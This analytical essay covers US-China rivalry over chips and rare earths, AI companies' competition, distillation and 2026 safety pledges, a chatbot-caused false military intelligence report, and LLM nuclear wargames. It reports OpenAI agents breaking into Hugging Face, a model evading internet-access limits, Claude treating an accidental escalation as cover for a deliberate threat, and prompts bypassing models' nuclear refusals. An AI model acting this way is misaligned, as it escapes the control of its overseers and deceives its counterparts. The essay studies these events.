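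Replacing Chinese rare earths has been slow. China restricted shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing captain Japan had detained. Japan then invested in an Australian mining company, used less of the metals and built up stocks. More than a decade later, China still supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earths, down from about 90%. The United States is spending more and may move faster, but new separation plants take years to build and need skilled workers, who are scarce outside China.

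China's progress with chips is harder to judge. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes a Chinese analyst as saying that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running trained models. It also reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in a year, but that capacity includes many ordinary chips, so the increase is weak evidence of progress in AI. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in showing that American controls fail, but another analyst it quotes concedes that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time". He says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, remain a bottleneck.

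The truce could become less stable if one side escapes its dependence well before the other, much as missile defences threatened to upset the nuclear balance. If China made its own advanced chips but still controlled the world's magnets, it could put pressure on the United States with little fear of retaliation. The United States would have the same advantage if it found other sources of rare earths first. Neither is close to that point, but a government that expected the other to get there first might use its leverage while it still worked.

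### Taiwan's chips as a deterrent

China and the United States both depend on Taiwan's chip factories, and some people think this discourages war. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. On this view, China would hesitate to invade because it would lose chips its industries need, and the United States would be more likely to defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers of materials, software and spare parts in Europe, Japan and the United States.

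A war over Taiwan would cause economic losses far beyond the chip industry. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that it would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year and America's by about 7%. A government deciding on economic grounds alone would not start such a war. Critics reply that Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as part of China and might accept enormous losses to prevent its independence. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main customer for its gas. Taiwan had avoided invasion for decades before it had a chip industry, so the lack of an invasion since then is weak evidence that the chips protect it.

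American export controls may also be weakening the deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip industry. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China still buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, but it has already lost legal access to the best ones, so it has less to lose from a war. American AI companies would lose their main supply. If China's leaders came to fear that the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI, they could see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to stop it without striking the American mainland. A blockade would still risk war with the United States and badly damage China's own economy. Taiwan's chip industry may therefore continue to deter China in normal times but become a target in the kind of crisis that MAIM's supporters describe.

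In *Broken Nest* (2021), two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that their loss would be certain. This would be deterrence by punishment, but China might doubt that Taiwan would destroy its own most valuable industry. The threat also weakens as China builds its own chip factories.

TSMC is moving some production abroad and has announced plans to invest $165 billion in the United States. Many Taiwanese worry that Americans will care less about defending the island once they can get their chips from Arizona. But factories elsewhere would also reduce the damage a blockade could do to American AI, which would make a blockade less tempting for China. The new plants will take years to match Taiwan's output, so the United States remains exposed to a blockade for now.

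## Rivalry and restraint among AI companies

AI companies depend on rivals that could hurt them. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, although SpaceX's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Companies can copy each other's models or refuse to supply each other. An accident at one company can also harm others, directly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or by turning customers and governments against the whole industry. Any restraint among them has to come from contracts, the law, fear of losing business or fear of what their own systems might do.

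### Copying by distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the original model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn to reason similarly. The developer can also have the original model grade the new one's attempts, then train the new one to earn higher grades. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

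In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

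| Developer | Alleged exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, and image analysis | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
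| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Such copying is difficult to spot. The alleged exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The resellers made the pattern harder to see by mixing this traffic with requests from ordinary customers.

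Proving what a developer did with the answers is even harder. Anthropic can see Claude's answers but not another company's training data. A finished model contains no record of its sources, and it may have picked up Claude's habits from text that other people posted online. DeepSeek drew a similar distinction in 2025, after OpenAI accused it of copying. It told reviewers for the journal Nature that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data would have included some AI-generated text.

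The evidence against MiniMax is the most persuasive. Anthropic says it was monitoring MiniMax when it released a new Claude model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The evidence that DeepSeek gained much is weaker, because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. As with GTG-1002, Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports chip controls and argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models. Its complaint about taking without permission is slightly awkward, since in 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

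Anthropic responded almost entirely with deterrence by denial. It built tools to detect the pattern, tightened checks on new accounts and shared technical clues with other laboratories and cloud companies. It had few ways to punish companies that were not supposed to be its customers.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI had more leverage over SpaceX because the two had a contract. Cursor is a programming tool whose users can choose between several companies' AI models. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, bought Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

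On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. The company explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

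OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the move as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument" that would strengthen Codex. But the harm to Cursor would have been limited, because programmers could still have connected it to OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that also covers its Astra models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger protections on how the models and their outputs are used. The companies have not published the terms, but a supplier trying to prevent distillation would restrict the use of outputs.

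TechCrunch, as cited by Clubic, speculates that OpenAI settled because it wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX settled to protect a product it had just bought and perhaps to rent computing power to OpenAI. If so, each company held back because it needed the other's business, whereas MiniMax had no such business with Anthropic to lose. The United States and China held back over chips and rare earths for much the same reason.

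### A model of the race

Distillation and cut-offs mostly affect who earns the money. Competition becomes more dangerous if it makes companies careless with powerful systems. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013.

In their model several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is

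*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.3 and team B has 1.0, each knows this, and each cares only about winning. If both choose full safety, A wins by 0.3 and there is no disaster. B gets nothing from that, so it cuts its safety to 0.6 and takes the lead. A then has to cut its own safety to regain the lead.

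| | A's safety | B's safety | A's score | B's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are fully careful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | A | 0% |
| B cuts safety | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B | 40% |
| A responds | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A | 20% |
| B cuts again | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B | 60% |
| B has nothing left to cut | just under 0.3 | 0.0 | just over 1.0 | 1.0 | A | about 70% |

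A still wins in the end, but its chance of a safe victory has fallen from 100% to about 30%. B gets nothing, as before. An agreement to stay fully careful would have been much better for A and no worse for B. But if A kept to such an agreement, B could cut its own safety to just under 0.7 and have nearly a 70% chance of the whole prize.

The leader's safety in this example equals its lead. With a lead of 1 or more, A could be fully safe, while with a lead of 0.1 the chance of disaster would be 90%. The risk also depends on how much the teams mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. If B considered a safe victory for A half as good as its own, A could keep its safety at 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster. B would gain nothing by overtaking, because it would have to lower its safety to 0.3, and a 30% chance of the full prize is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of half.

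Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams and more information can each increase the danger. The table shows the results for teams that care only about winning and whose capabilities are random values between 0 and 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
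| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With more teams, the leader's nearest rival is usually closer behind. Each team also has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks. More surprisingly, knowing its position can make a team less cautious. A team that doesn't know may be well ahead, and cutting safety would then endanger a victory it was going to have anyway. That reason for caution disappears if the team knows it is slightly behind.

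This result conflicts with the usual view that openness makes rivals safer, but it depends on the model's assumptions. If capabilities fell between 0 and 1, and two teams each valued the other's safe victory half as much as their own, revealing every team's capability would reduce the risk from 56% to 42%. The model also covers only information about capability. If teams could see one another's safety levels and respond to any cut, they could keep an agreement more easily.

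Real companies release new AI systems every few months rather than running a single race for a single prize. A careless company may lose customers or face new laws well before any catastrophe, and safety work can also improve a product. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does indicate that a company with a small lead over a rival it does not trust should have much to lose from being cautious.

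Distillation makes that problem worse by shrinking leads. If copying reduced A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, A would have to give up another 0.2 of safety. But a developer that relies on copying cannot easily overtake the model it copies, and it has less to copy if the leader slows down or keeps a model private. A leader whose pursuers are mostly imitators may therefore lose less by slowing down than it would in the formal model.

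### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, which ties its safeguards to the abilities of its models. The news site Semafor reported that the company had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the model of competing teams, in which only a team with a large lead can be careful. By June, Anthropic had also made a slowdown pledge, which applied only if every competitor did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

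Yet Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably used up much of the company's lead of several months. A company that gives up part of its lead for safety still fits the theoretical model, as long as it stays ahead.

OpenAI's pauses fit the theoretical model less well. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. In September, one of its AI models got around restrictions on internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. It did not wait for other companies to do the same. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the September pause set it back against competitors. The accidents may have convinced its managers that the danger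 was greater than they had thought. The theoretical model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that teams know the risk in advance. OpenAI had also just begun selling Astra, so a pause in training did less harm to its business than it would have a few months earlier.

Amodei tried to turn such pauses into a common policy. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that every company should treat the Hugging Face attack as if it had been responsible. He proposed three steps:

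- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted his support. But three days later, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. A company can be careful without a general agreement by delaying its own models, but Meta's delay did not slow its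 competitors.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Zuckerberg welcomed this as a "significant positive step".

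The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also does not limit the speed of development.

On 30 November Anthropic went somewhat further, saying it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They also wanted common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, which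 is the problem in the race model.

### Who depended on whom, and what outsiders could check

| Step in 2026 | Did it depend on rivals? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy (February) | Yes, on the size of its lead | The text, but not how Anthropic judges its lead |
| OpenAI's training pauses (August and September) | No | Its announcements, but not its training schedule |
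| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September) | No, and OpenAI promised to match them | Potentially a good deal, if the evaluators can publish |
| White House accord (September) | The companies signed together, but each manages its own controls | Whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait (November) | No | Release dates, but not when training starts or how staff use a model |

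Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, and listed the slower progress as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But the company also released new models in September and November, and it decides for itself what counts as safety research exempt from the 14-day wait.

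Embedded evaluators could answer some of these objections, since they could watch training and report whether the company kept its word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. They would also help in the race model, because they could tell rivals how careful a company was being without revealing how capable its next model was.

Some of OpenAI's proposals would reveal how capable its models are. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI promised to regularly publish results for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Governments trying to judge who is ahead would like better figures. But if companies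 cared only about winning the race, one that learned it was slightly behind would have more reason to cut corners.

Some explanations for the companies' restraint are less flattering. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, as saying that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve its standards also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. A six-week delay that saves money and leaves products on schedule is weak evidence that a company would accept a long and costly one, though neither argument shows that the pauses were fake.

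### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law could prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. Since 1890, it has prohibited agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement like a cartel's limit on production. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

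Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defence and held that arguments that competition is dangerous in a particular industry should be made to Congress.

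A company can safely announce its own pause and hope that others follow. A promise to slow down if a named rival does the same would work better in the race model, but it looks more like a bargain the law forbids. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, which are generally easier to defend than agreed release dates. But the accord is not a law, and the president's signature would not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

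Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and to make certain safeguards a condition of training or releasing the most powerful models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide where the frontier is.

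In the two-team example, a legal minimum safety level would greatly reduce the chance of disaster. If both teams had to keep their safety at 0.5 or above, B's best possible score would be 0.5. A could then choose a safety level just under 0.8 and still win, which would reduce the chance of disaster from about 70% to about 20%. With a minimum of 0.7, A could choose almost full safety and still win.

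But if the safety minimum of 0.5 applied only to A, A could score no more than 0.8. B would win by setting its safety just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 80%. American legislators would face this problem with Chinese developers, which they cannot regulate directly and which did not sign the accord. This problem helps explain why Amodei wants both talks with China and continued chip controls. If A's lead were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it could meet the minimum and still beat an unregulated B.

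## A false intelligence report and simulated nuclear crises

An AI company's customers can trust a wrong answer even when the company is careful. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after receiving intelligence that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

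### How the error spread

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

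The military began planning to intercept the ship. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the original intelligence. They found that the chatbot was wrong, and the military called off the operation.

| Stage | What happened | What could have caught the error |
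|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | The analyst reads the evidence behind the answer |
| Drafting | The analyst uses AI to write up the finding | The report marks which claims came from a chatbot |
| Circulation | The report goes out through military channels | A second analyst compares it with its sources |
| Planning | The military prepares to intercept the ship | Commanders ask for separate confirmation before aircraft take off |
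| Final review | Officials examine the original intelligence | This check worked |

The military may have tried some of the earlier checks. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, nobody has disclosed what verification took place before the report circulated, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence. Officials caught the error by comparing the claim with intelligence they already had, and anyone with access to that intelligence could have done the same before the aircraft took off.

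The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Putting an answer from a chat window into a standard report makes it look like an analyst's considered judgement instead of something provisional, and many readers of such reports cannot see the intercepts behind them. Shanahan warns of a similar problem around nuclear command, where AI may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not address this problem, because people can still decide on a false premise, as they did in every decision about the Chinese ship.

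The quality of such checks matters because so many people use these tools. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Suppose that chatbots in a large military produce 400 serious errors a year, and that each error has to get past three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of the errors that reach it. On average, one error would get through every two and a half years. If the first two readers trusted polished reports too much and each caught only half of the errors, ten a year would get through. BOL News reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single system for verifying what their AI tools produce.

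### How close it came to a war

The public evidence is thin, because all of it comes from CNN's unnamed sources and other outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, two described the boarding party and aircraft, and only one said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Hawaii command have not commented. Nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A source who wanted to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, or to protect a colleague, would also have a reason to emphasise the chatbot's part in the mistake.

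Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction and that people ignored it because they were preoccupied with vaguer fears of rogue AI. He has a point about the lack of attention, but extinction would have required several further steps. The crew might have submitted to a search, and China might have only protested.

A similar incident in 1993 did not involve AI. The United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise and China was furious, but neither side opened fire.

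An armed boarding in 2026 would have been riskier. China's navy is much stronger now, the region was already at war, and the Americans were not waiting for China to agree to an inspection. If the report was "entirely false", as one source told CNN, Chinese officials could have found that the stated reason for the boarding was untrue and taken it for a pretext. They would have found it hard to believe that a chatbot was to blame. The two governments also did not yet have the incident channel they announced in September.

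### Models playing national leaders

The ship incident shows how a model can give people false information. Researchers have mostly studied a different danger, that a model might recommend force too readily.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames with five models. In each game, AI agents controlled eight fictional countries, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues add in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the escalation was sudden and rarely ended in nuclear use. Rivera's team scored how escalation developed over time, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the team's design to study other kinds of military misconduct.

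The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models in that study as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Jensen and colleagues put it more cautiously, writing that models' responses can be more aggressive and shift with changes to the scenario. The tendency may be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation* repeated Rivera's wargame with two simple changes and reported much less escalation.

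Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

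The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions without numbers, but Payne gave each option a value for scoring, such as 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Reached the level of limited nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
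|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. This count may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale puts a threat to destroy cities (850) above a strike on a military target (450). A model that only made the threat would still count as having reached the level of a strike.

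No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Nuclear threats were also poor deterrents. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, which included warnings and deployments as well as strikes.

The game's rules partly explain this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, so a model that held back usually lost ground. Some instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction.

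### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 escalated and won far more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all 8 appearances and won six of them. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

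He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, since the games with deadlines used different scenarios. The end of the game may also have distorted the choice. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. A real government would still have to deal with its enemy afterward. But governments can also feel that time is running out, and one that expected a rival to gain superintelligence within months might reason similarly.

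Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents turned its final warning in one game and its campaign of limited strikes in another into attacks on cities.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Small risks add up over many actions, as they do over repeated provocations. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 19 actions is 86%. At 1% per action, it would be 17%. Real accident rates are unknown, so Payne's percentages do not measure how often governments would have accidents.

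The models sometimes exploited their own accidental escalations. In one case, Claude reasoned that an unintended escalation, which its opponent could not recognise as accidental, might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

Payne concludes, largely from games in which models played themselves, that two sides with credible threats can escalate faster. This is one of his more surprising conclusions and, if true, would undermine the usual argument for deterrence. When Claude played Claude, both sides had high credibility and the game ended on turn 7. Both sides also had high credibility when GPT-5.2 played GPT-5.2, but that game ran for all 40 turns without reaching nuclear use. The two games also used different scenarios, so they provide little evidence about credibility in general.

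### How much the test changes the answer

Two later experiments also included GPT-5.2. Its results varied so much between tests that any description of it as warlike or restrained needs to specify the test.

| Experiment | The decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear option |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns against a model | Reached the level of limited use in 17% of appearances |
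| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis of 12 to 20 turns against a model | Reached the level of limited use in 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five possible responses | Threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, the range for all eight models |

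In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, presented as an academic game. Only the model's own country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory, so the design tests whether a model holds back when the rules give it no strategic reason to. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so the game format got around some of their caution.

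For some models, the decision to launch depended on the language used. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its country was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. But when its country was losing badly, it launched in 90% of Japanese runs too. Models sometimes launched more often in another language than in English. Gemini Pro 3.1, playing the winning side, launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and 100% of French runs.

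Touchent then told Claude to write out its analysis in a particular language. Given the same crisis and an English prompt, Claude launched in 40% of runs without this instruction, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped the model's associations, but he could not inspect its training data.

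Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers put different real countries in the same scenarios and asked eight models each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

The models chose nuclear options much less often than in the other two experiments, and nearly all the nuclear options they did choose were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation. The models had no opponent to beat and no score to improve, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's games.

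The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, whereas in an earlier benchmark described in *Managing Escalation*, models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

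Advice this inconsistent could make a crisis harder to manage. Two governments might ask the same model about the same confrontation and get different advice because they used different languages or described their own country differently. Neither could predict the other's advice by running the model, and even the same government might get different advice if it asked again.

### Johnson's challenge to the nuclear ceiling

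If AI makes errors more likely, it also weakens the idea that nuclear weapons set a firm limit on how far smaller conflicts can escalate. James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, makes this argument about a future war over Taiwan in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024). The paper contrasts a "red-line model" of the paradox, based on Snyder's reasoning that fighting below the nuclear threshold is fairly safe, with a "brinkmanship model", closer to Jervis's view, in which states use the risk of escalation to win concessions.

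Johnson thinks the red-line version dominates among strategists and policymakers, and that the ceiling it is supposed to set is "illusory". He thinks AI makes war faster and more complex, leaving people with less control over it. Better information does not necessarily help. Israel had excellent electronic surveillance in 2023 but still misjudged Hamas's intentions and capabilities.

He accepts that AI could improve early warning, but answers with an analogy from Jervis. Better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster until it was as frightening as before. Better warning can likewise encourage provocations. In the earlier example, a provocation was worthwhile only if the risk of all-out war was below 1%. If better warning cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, a government that had held back might go ahead. After four such provocations, it would have run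 a total risk of war of about 2%, whereas before it ran none.

Johnson illustrates his argument with two fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons contribute to a nuclear exchange between the United States and China. He does not claim that they predict anything. A story can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is, because the writer chooses the ending. Johnson objects that earlier scholars drew biased conclusions from a few well-known rivalries, yet a scenario written to end in a nuclear explosion is an even more selective case.

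The historical record cannot settle the matter either, because it is consistent with both the red-line model and a serious risk of nuclear war in each crisis. India and Pakistan have come through four crises since 1999 without nuclear war, but they would have had an 81% chance of doing so even if each crisis had carried a 5% risk.

The Chinese ship incident gives some support to only part of Johnson's argument. American officials came close to using force against another nuclear power because of an error they had not noticed, and they do not seem to have intended a test of wills with China. But they found the mistake in time, and the case does not show that boarding the ship would have led to a wider war. The incident also began with intelligence analysis, not with the fast-moving weapons that Johnson emphasises.

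### What the simulations can show about governments

These experiments can show how models respond to particular instructions and how easily their advice changes, which is useful to a government deciding whether to buy such a system. Payne also hopes simulations can help strategists explore how crises develop, provided researchers first establish where models do and do not reason like people.

Payne's games do not show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. He compares the models with leaders since 1945, whose decisions risked real deaths. People playing his game might also use nuclear weapons freely, since they would lose only a game. A fair comparison would put human players under the same rules, though even experts would not feel what Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. Payne also notes that the human record is short. Leaders may be less reluctant to use nuclear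 weapons than that record suggests, because no crisis has yet put them under enough pressure.

Real governments also differ from the models in Payne's game, which can order a nuclear strike at once. A president has advisers who may object and officers who have to carry out the order. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For most governments, the more immediate concern is how AI affects the information and options that people consider.

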